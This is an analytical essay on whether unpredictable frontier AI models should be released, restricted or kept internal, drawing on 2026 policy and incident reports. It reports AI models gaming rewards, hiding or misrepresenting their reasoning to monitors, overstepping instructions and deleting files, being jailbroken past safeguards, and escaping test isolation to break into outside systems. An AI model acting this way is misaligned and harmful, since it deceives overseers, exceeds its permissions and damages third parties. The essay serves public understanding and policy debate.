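In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that recent advances had made these models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

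The sources blamed reinforcement learning for some of this, because more capable models find better ways to game their rewards and may bypass safety measures to get a higher score. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

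Anonymous sources can show that several people close to both companies have serious doubts, but not how common those doubts are. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the companies, and two dozen sources could be half of a safety team or a tiny fraction of the workforce. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Without names or test results, nobody outside the companies can check the claim that some models are impossible to control.

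Public evidence supports parts of the account. For example, GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its written reasoning, which makes hidden reasoning more plausible. In the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the internal debate. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

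Testimony from named employees would be stronger evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control. Her demand applies only to release and would allow research to continue.

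### Who has the authority to say no?

Even people who welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra objected that the company had made it alone. Jackson thought the decision was probably right but called it negligent to rely on any private company to judge whether its own model was safe enough. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by KBC, called the decision a welcome sign and said government-approved regulators should also check safety. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only if the companies agree.

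This complaint would hold even if models were predictable, because a company could know exactly what its model would do and still have no right to choose which risks everyone else must bear. The 2023 letter said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. In November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly warned that AI was transferring power from states to a small number of companies and individuals. According to Business Standard, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing the risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight.

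Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission), it can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. However, companies do not need the Commission's approval before each release.

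The Commission has moved cautiously. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

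It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official thinks it could apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission's authority is clearest after a company releases a model, which is too late to address critics' worries about what happens before release.

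Lawmakers can write a simple ban when they know what they want to prevent, but not for an ability that has yet to appear. On 2 December 2026, for example, the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

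American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law makes companies wait for approval before releasing a model. State authorities can still investigate, and Virkkunen said in November that several were doing so.

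Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made promises in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might find problems that a company had missed or played down. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives neither the auditor nor the government any legal power to stop a release.

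### Is unpredictability a good enough reason to withhold a model?

Regulators approve drugs without knowing all their rare side effects. A reaction that none of 3,000 trial participants has could still affect 1,000 in a million patients. Software companies also routinely release programs with undiscovered faults. If uncertainty alone were a reason to withhold a product, no drug, computer program or existing language model could have been released.

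Newman and colleagues think the comparison with drugs supports their side. Food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to decide alone whether their products are safe. Independent institutions decide how much risk is acceptable and enforce the rules. On this view, unknown effects are tolerable when someone other than the seller has weighed them against the benefits.

Language models also differ from drugs in ways that favour the critics. A drug has a stated use and dose and mostly affects the person who takes it, whereas a model will attempt almost any task and may harm people who never used it. Attackers also try thousands of prompts to find the most harmful one, which patients do not do with pills. Ordinary software does roughly what its programmers wrote, so it is less likely than a model to have an unexpected skill. However, a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users within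 about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Recalling a drug from patients' homes takes much longer.

The 2023 letter cites other precedents, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Societies have restricted such work because its effects could be catastrophic. Opponents of this work, though, could say fairly precisely what they feared.

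To justify a delay, critics also need a reason to think that waiting would help. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability its developer has missed, and that six more months of testing would find it half the time. Waiting then has a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as losing six months of the model's benefits, the expected harm prevented is ten times the loss from waiting. If it would be only 50 times as bad, releasing the model is better. And if more testing would find nothing, a six-month delay only postpones the harm, however unpredictable the model is.

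Critics who want a temporary pause should be able to say what people would learn or build in the meantime. The signatories of the 2023 letter, for example, wanted developers to spend a six-month pause writing safety protocols. Critics who think no amount of testing would help need to argue for something closer to a ban, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Critics focus on more capable models because these could do more harm, even though older ones have been unpredictable too. Bing sent hostile messages, and some people lost files because of a mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar mistake by a model that can break into well-defended systems could do far more damage, even if unexpected behaviour became no more common. Whether this justifies withholding such a model also depends on how much would be lost by waiting, and defenders of release think the loss would be large.

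## What is the case for releasing them?

Defenders of release mostly accept that developers cannot foresee everything a new model will do. Some say developers learn how a model behaves by letting people use it, and that society needs time with each model to prepare for the next. Others say withholding models leaves too much power with a few companies, that one more model often adds little to existing dangers, and that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. The argument about learning from use favours a hosted service, which the developer can change or withdraw, whereas the argument about power mainly favours open weights.

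### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to learn from their use and let society adapt. Some of the best evidence for it comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to selected outside developers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and malicious code. It stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model, and their purposes were much more varied than it had expected, including racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products.

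OpenAI also found that one of its safeguards had the wrong target. It had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles. A trial with longer outputs showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

OpenAI has since made the argument more broadly. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing less powerful systems first, to avoid having only one chance to get a very powerful one right. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that laboratory testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a model. In March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* claimed that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects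 the emergent behaviour of AI to become harder to predict, and gives this as a reason to deploy it iteratively. Critics of release share this expectation but conclude from it that companies should hold models back.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, co-wrote the 2022 account of GPT-3 but objected to the 2025 post. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, the less a developer knew about a model, the easier it would be to justify releasing it. OpenAI did not state that rule and promised to act before risks fully materialised, but it did not say in the post how much evidence of danger would stop a release.

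Developers can also sometimes learn from a model's use without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use that exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and calls this iterative deployment too. Evidence that developers learn from use therefore does not always support public release.

### Has the learning worked?

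Some faults exposed by public use became less common in later models. OpenAI improved GPT-4 with the help of answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect, and says the model was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The company's software for detecting prohibited content also helped it filter later training data. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and other changes to the models may have contributed. GPT-4o's flattery is a simpler case, because users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

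Other faults returned or got worse. Goblins became more common in two later models after OpenAI had measured them. OpenAI already knew from its tests that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to overstep instructions, so the users who lost files did not reveal a new problem, and the tendency came back in GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies do not reliably learn from each other's releases either. Grok copied a hostile tone, as Bing had done before it.

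The evidence that public use exposes a model's faults is stronger than the evidence that developers then fix them. Releasing a model to learn about its faults works when the early harms are small and observable, the developer can reverse them, and there is time to act before the next model arrives.

Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. A developer that starts with 30,000 users should expect about three cases, and has a 95 per cent chance of at least one. If it admitted 500 million users at once, it should expect 50,000 cases. But if only one victim in ten recognises and reports the harm, the developer would need to start with 300,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one report, and about 30 of them would be harmed. Limiting the number of initial users would not contain the harm if the first case were an engineered epidemic.

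Time may be the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI took about five months to explain the goblins. At the rate it released models between July and November 2026, a fault that took as long to explain could pass into two more models before OpenAI understood it.

### Time for society to adapt

Release can help other people get ready even if the developer learns nothing from it. Schools, courts and security teams cannot do much to prepare for a model they have never seen. OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves, and let governments regulate it while the stakes were relatively low. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built systems around it, such as seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

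Computer security is a closer precedent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Fuzzers are programs that test software with large numbers of unusual inputs, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

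Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the same to happen automatically with AI. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended, and the two researchers think AI will put many of them at real risk.

The comparison with cars also shows how slow adaptation can be. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), notes that societies have had more than a century to develop transport safety standards, and that people did not at first hold carmakers responsible for safety. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would leave time for new rules. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Another reply,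 *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It still opposes slowing defenders while their adversaries speed up, which is a better argument for giving new models to defenders than for releasing them to everyone.

Releasing models quickly does not slow the arrival of new ones. If companies trained models twice as fast and released each one immediately, society would see every model but have half as long to respond to it. Anyone who wants society to have time to adapt should therefore care about the pace of training as well as access. OpenAI has accepted some of this argument. In 2023 it wrote that slowing down might be important to let society adapt, and in June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

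### Who would control withheld models?

Altman contrasts a possible future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which that power is spread among many people. He prefers the second, and wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. A developer can still use a model it withholds from the public, so it could gain an advantage in science, software or finance that outsiders could neither match nor examine.

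A hosted service only partly solves this problem, because the company can still raise the price, change the model or close an account. Open weights give users more control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a closed model's developer alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who adapt an open model can decide for themselves. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, while companies regularly retire hosted ones.

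Open-weight models have practical advantages for people the large companies serve poorly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can adapt these models to languages with little training text, run them without an internet connection, and keep sensitive data on their own premises. Independent testers can attack a model with the same tools a criminal would use, which makes the tests more realistic.

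It is less clear that open weights reduce the power of large companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls their effect on competition a key gap in the evidence. It notes that a company can gain influence when others build on its free models, as many did with Meta's Llama. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the computing to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. People who adapt such a model may still depend on a large company to train the next one, and on the same few chip makers. Developers of open models also usually cannot see how people use them, so they lose some of the learning that iterative deployment promises.

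Releasing models spreads power more widely, but it also spreads the ability to do harm, and nobody can take published weights back. Not all critics of concentrated power want more models released. The AI Now Institute, for instance, wanted regulators to constrain large developers. That could check a company's power without giving everyone its model, but only if regulators have access to the company's internal workings and governments do not abuse that access.

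### How much risk does one more model add?

A model that can give dangerous advice adds little danger if people can easily get the same advice elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging open models by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing models and tools. The list shows the six steps of their assessment applied to one misuse, sexual images of real people made without their consent. This misuse involves image generators rather than language models, but the method is the same.

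1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Individuals and online groups make these images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Establish the risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Examine existing defences. Social networks can limit the spread of the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates their removal. The software itself runs on ordinary computers and is already widespread.
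4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can finetune an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without much skill. They can also easily get round its safeguards. Several real cases had caused clear harm.
5. Consider how easily new defences could reduce the risk. Many of the models can run on an iPhone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on versions made for this purpose, and on the images, is more realistic.
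6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will keep misusing the old ones, perhaps on encrypted or anonymous platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They considered the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models too. They made that judgement in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can now turn many known flaws into working attacks, so researchers would need to reassess the risk before an open model became that capable.

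The answer also depends on what the released model is compared with. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of biology and its ability to troubleshoot experiments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model and about level with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts. On this test, gpt-oss offered little that people could not already download, though it offered something close to expert help compared with having no language model.

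*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns against a shift towards comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available. If every release raises the yearly chance of some disaster by 0.1 percentage points, 20 releases raise it by 2 points, although no single release looks serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Some safety policies also allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if companies also compare their models with those they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

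A blunter critique, *Marginal risk is BS*, compares AI companies to a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Marginal risk, properly calculated, would not excuse that laboratory. If a second one independently ran the same risk, the combined chance would be 1.99 per cent a month, and each would still add 0.99 percentage points. The added risk is small only when one source of harm can replace another, as when a scammer refused by one model can use a different one. A new model that deletes its users' files adds to the harm from older models instead of replacing it.

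Marginal risk is therefore a better measure for misuse than for a model's own faults. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for deliberate misuse, and acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. Researchers can use it to show that a familiar danger is smaller than critics fear, but not to address the critics' worry about abilities that nobody has listed.

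### Stopping misuse outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think attempts to make such a model will fail because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. In a phishing attack, for example, a criminal might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, choose targets and write each one a personal email. None of these tasks is harmful in itself, and a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest marketers.

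Supporters of release would put the main defences at the point of attack. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training already protect people from phishing by human criminals. For biological weapons, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and authorities could track access to dangerous materials. Many of these defences work whether a person or a model planned the attack, so defenders do not need to know in advance exactly what a new model can do.

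In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on releasing models depend on a single chokepoint. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks that emergent risks unknown even to developers can justify government bans on releases. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and a cheaper way to train models could make a ban ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

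These defences cost AI companies little, however, and much of the burden of building and paying for them falls on governments, hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan want heavy public investment but call governments' record so far underwhelming. Defences against phishing also took decades to develop, and there might be no defence against a new kind of attack.

Downstream defences are weakest when the harm happens inside a conversation. When GPT-4o praised a user's bad idea, there was no filter between the model and the user. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media, where harm is hard to trace and neither markets nor regulators have dealt with it well. Their more encouraging example is self-driving cars. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. But this happened partly because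 a regulator could revoke Cruise's licence, and American developers do not need a licence to release a language model.

The two researchers think the same defences would help against AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, and they consider catastrophic versions of that danger speculative. An agent that breaks into a company's systems exploits some of the same weaknesses as a human hacker, so fixing them hinders both. But an agent doesn't need to break into a computer if a user has already given it full access.

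### What advocates want now, and what they stand to gain

Several prominent advocates have a financial interest in release. OpenAI sells access to its models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed in 2025 that learning from deployed systems suited its commercial strategy. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* said the April 2026 principles also served to justify the company's business decisions. Z.AI, which employs three of the eight contributors to Tse and colleagues' framework, releases open models. Kapoor and colleagues' paper had 25 authors, including people at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, all of which develop or host open models. Companies that sell closed models, however, would gain from rules that removed free competitors. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to evidence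 that outsiders can check.

Advocates have also attached conditions to their support. In April 2026 Altman said he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give users less freedom to make society more resilient. In November Pachocki went further and proposed common limits on training, a more specific version of the general call for coordination that he and Altman had published in June, but he did not turn against public release. The same month, Tse and colleagues argued that because developers of open models cannot add most safeguards after release, they should set more cautious thresholds for dangerous abilities than developers of closed models. They added that the benefits of openness alone do not settle whether a company should publish any particular frontier model.

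Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose broad restrictions on release, accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In a 2025 post, it described options it might choose instead, such as limiting a model to trusted users, running it only in constrained environments, or releasing technologies the model had developed while keeping the model private.

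## Does restricted access or internal use avoid the problem?

A developer that is unsure about a model can widen access in steps, give the strongest abilities only to selected users, or keep the model for its own staff, instead of releasing it to everyone or scrapping it. Companies tried all three in 2026, with mixed results.

### When staged release reduces harm

Suppose a language model has a flaw that would do harm H if everyone had access. The developer first admits a share f of its eventual users. With probability d, this stage exposes the flaw and the developer withdraws the model. Otherwise it goes on to admit everyone else. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, then:

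expected harm = H[f + (1 − f)(1 − d)]

The first users suffer their share of the harm, f, whatever happens, and the rest suffer theirs only if the first stage fails. If f is 0.05 and the first stage's chance of success, d, is 0.6, the expected harm is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4)H, or 0.43H, where H is the total harm if both groups are affected.

| Share of users admitted first (f) | Chance of exposure and withdrawal (d) | Expected harm |
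|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.43H |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.41H |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.15H |
| 0.05 | 0 | H |

Shrinking the initial group of users from 5 per cent of the total to 1 per cent barely reduces the remaining harm, but raising the chance of catching the flaw from 0.6 to 0.9 removes about two thirds of it.

A smaller first group can make things worse, because it is less likely to run into a rare flaw. Suppose a fault harms one user in a million, the service will eventually have 500 million users, and one victim in ten reports the harm. A first stage of 5 per cent has 25 million users, which gives an expected 2.5 reports and a 92 per cent chance of at least one. A first stage of 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of producing a report, so the expected harm stays at about 95 per cent of what it would be if the service were released to everyone at once.

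There is no gain if the flaw appears only at full scale, for instance when very large numbers of agents interact. Then d is 0 and the expected harm is H. If the weights are already public, d is also 0, because the first users may well expose the flaw but the developer cannot withdraw the model. A restricted release of weights can have the same result, since Solaiman found that developers cannot reliably control who gets a copy.

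The formula also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. This assumption is reasonable for a model that flatters people or deletes their files, but poor for one that could help a single person cause a disaster. If one user in a million would attempt that, a first stage of 25 million people would include about 25 of them. For this kind of danger, the developer needs to focus more on who gets access than on how many people do.

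### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because, according to KBC, the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which selected organisations could use it. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

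Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and modify a complex program can also find its weaknesses. This supports the argument that general training produces specific dangerous abilities. But Anthropic discovered the ability before release, so it could restrict it.

The main purpose of this first stage was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. These repairs could reduce harm even if the partners found nothing wrong with Mythos Preview itself. If they prevent a share q of the later harm, the formula becomes H[f + (1 − f)(1 − d)(1 − q)]. If the selected partners cause no harm themselves, f is effectively 0. If d is also 0 and q is 0.3, the expected harm is 0.7H.

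By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. It was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the best available tools. Restricting access to trusted defenders therefore also leaves most defenders without the model.

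In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with such abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later, it released a model of this class to the public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When they block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still gain little. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the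 public* (2026) reports the company's early estimate that at least 95 per cent of sessions never used the older model.

Three days later both models were offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company received a government order on 12 June that cited national security authorities and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

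Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

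The government's reasons are less well documented. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, also reports that the order followed a finding by Amazon. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a later letter from Lutnick that allowed some partners to use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards" were in place, which fits a concern about safeguards.

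Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders with access to the other models could repeat the comparison.

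The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

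A company can evidently withdraw a hosted model within hours, as the staged-release calculation assumes. But a withdrawal can go further than the problem requires. The Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards, yet under the order defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, which was meant to help them. It is also hard to decide which flaws justify withdrawal. Before the launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up. It argued that if every one of them justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

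Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale could make decisions to withdraw models more consistent, though companies that sell models should not be the only ones to write it.

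The dispute also affected OpenAI, which initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he did not like "the government picking the customers". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and set out in law. Restricted access requires somebody to choose who gets in, and when the government chooses, it gains some of the power that defenders of release worry about leaving with companies.

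### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

In September, OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model as Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra did this with a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI planned to make the model broadly available but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to more defenders.

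As with Fable and Mythos, both groups use the same underlying model, so the restriction depends entirely on the safeguards that keep the public from using its hidden abilities. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

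A developer also has to know about an ability before it can restrict it. Anthropic and OpenAI both limited cyber functions because they had tested them and found them dangerous. If either model had a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test, the public got access to it at release. Restricting functions therefore works well against known dangers but does almost nothing about abilities the developer has missed, which are the concern in the argument from broad training data. Keeping the whole model from the public would address both kinds of danger, at least for misuse by the public.

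OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious users from harmful actions that a model takes without authorisation. It notes that unauthorised actions can also happen during internal development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Incidents that needed no public release

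Models can do harm while a company is still testing them. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs.

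An internal research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it, according to CyberScoop. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use from 9 July, was also involved, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own tests, which ran the models with reduced safeguards. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated it.

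OpenAI missed a chance to stop the tests earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In the staged-release calculation, this would count as a failure, because a warning lowers expected harm only if somebody acts on it.

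Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. Anthropic says it began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

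Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the models were asked to attack computer systems and ran without safeguards that Anthropic applies to released models. It is more worrying that Anthropic overlooked the earliest incident, from April, for about three months and started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Even a company with complete logs of internal use may not know what its models have done.

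Sharing a model with outside testers carries some of the same risk. OpenAI has disclosed that a configuration mistake let its models reach the internet during exercises that Irregular, a security company that tests them, had meant to isolate. Anthropic's three breaches also resulted from evaluations it ran with Irregular. Critics of release want more independent testing, and these incidents are a reason to secure that testing better, since several developers may depend on the same few testers.

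### What internal use does prevent

Anthropic told Mills in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the July incidents support this for models that act on their own. The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model as well as release.

Internal use can even have weaker safeguards than public release. OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and believes that those on its public service at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in remarks reported by KBC that the company wants development to be safe in either case but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Companies can also set stricter standards for internal use. After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools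 with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case before restarting it. OpenAI says that securing these environments caused great cost and delays to its research.

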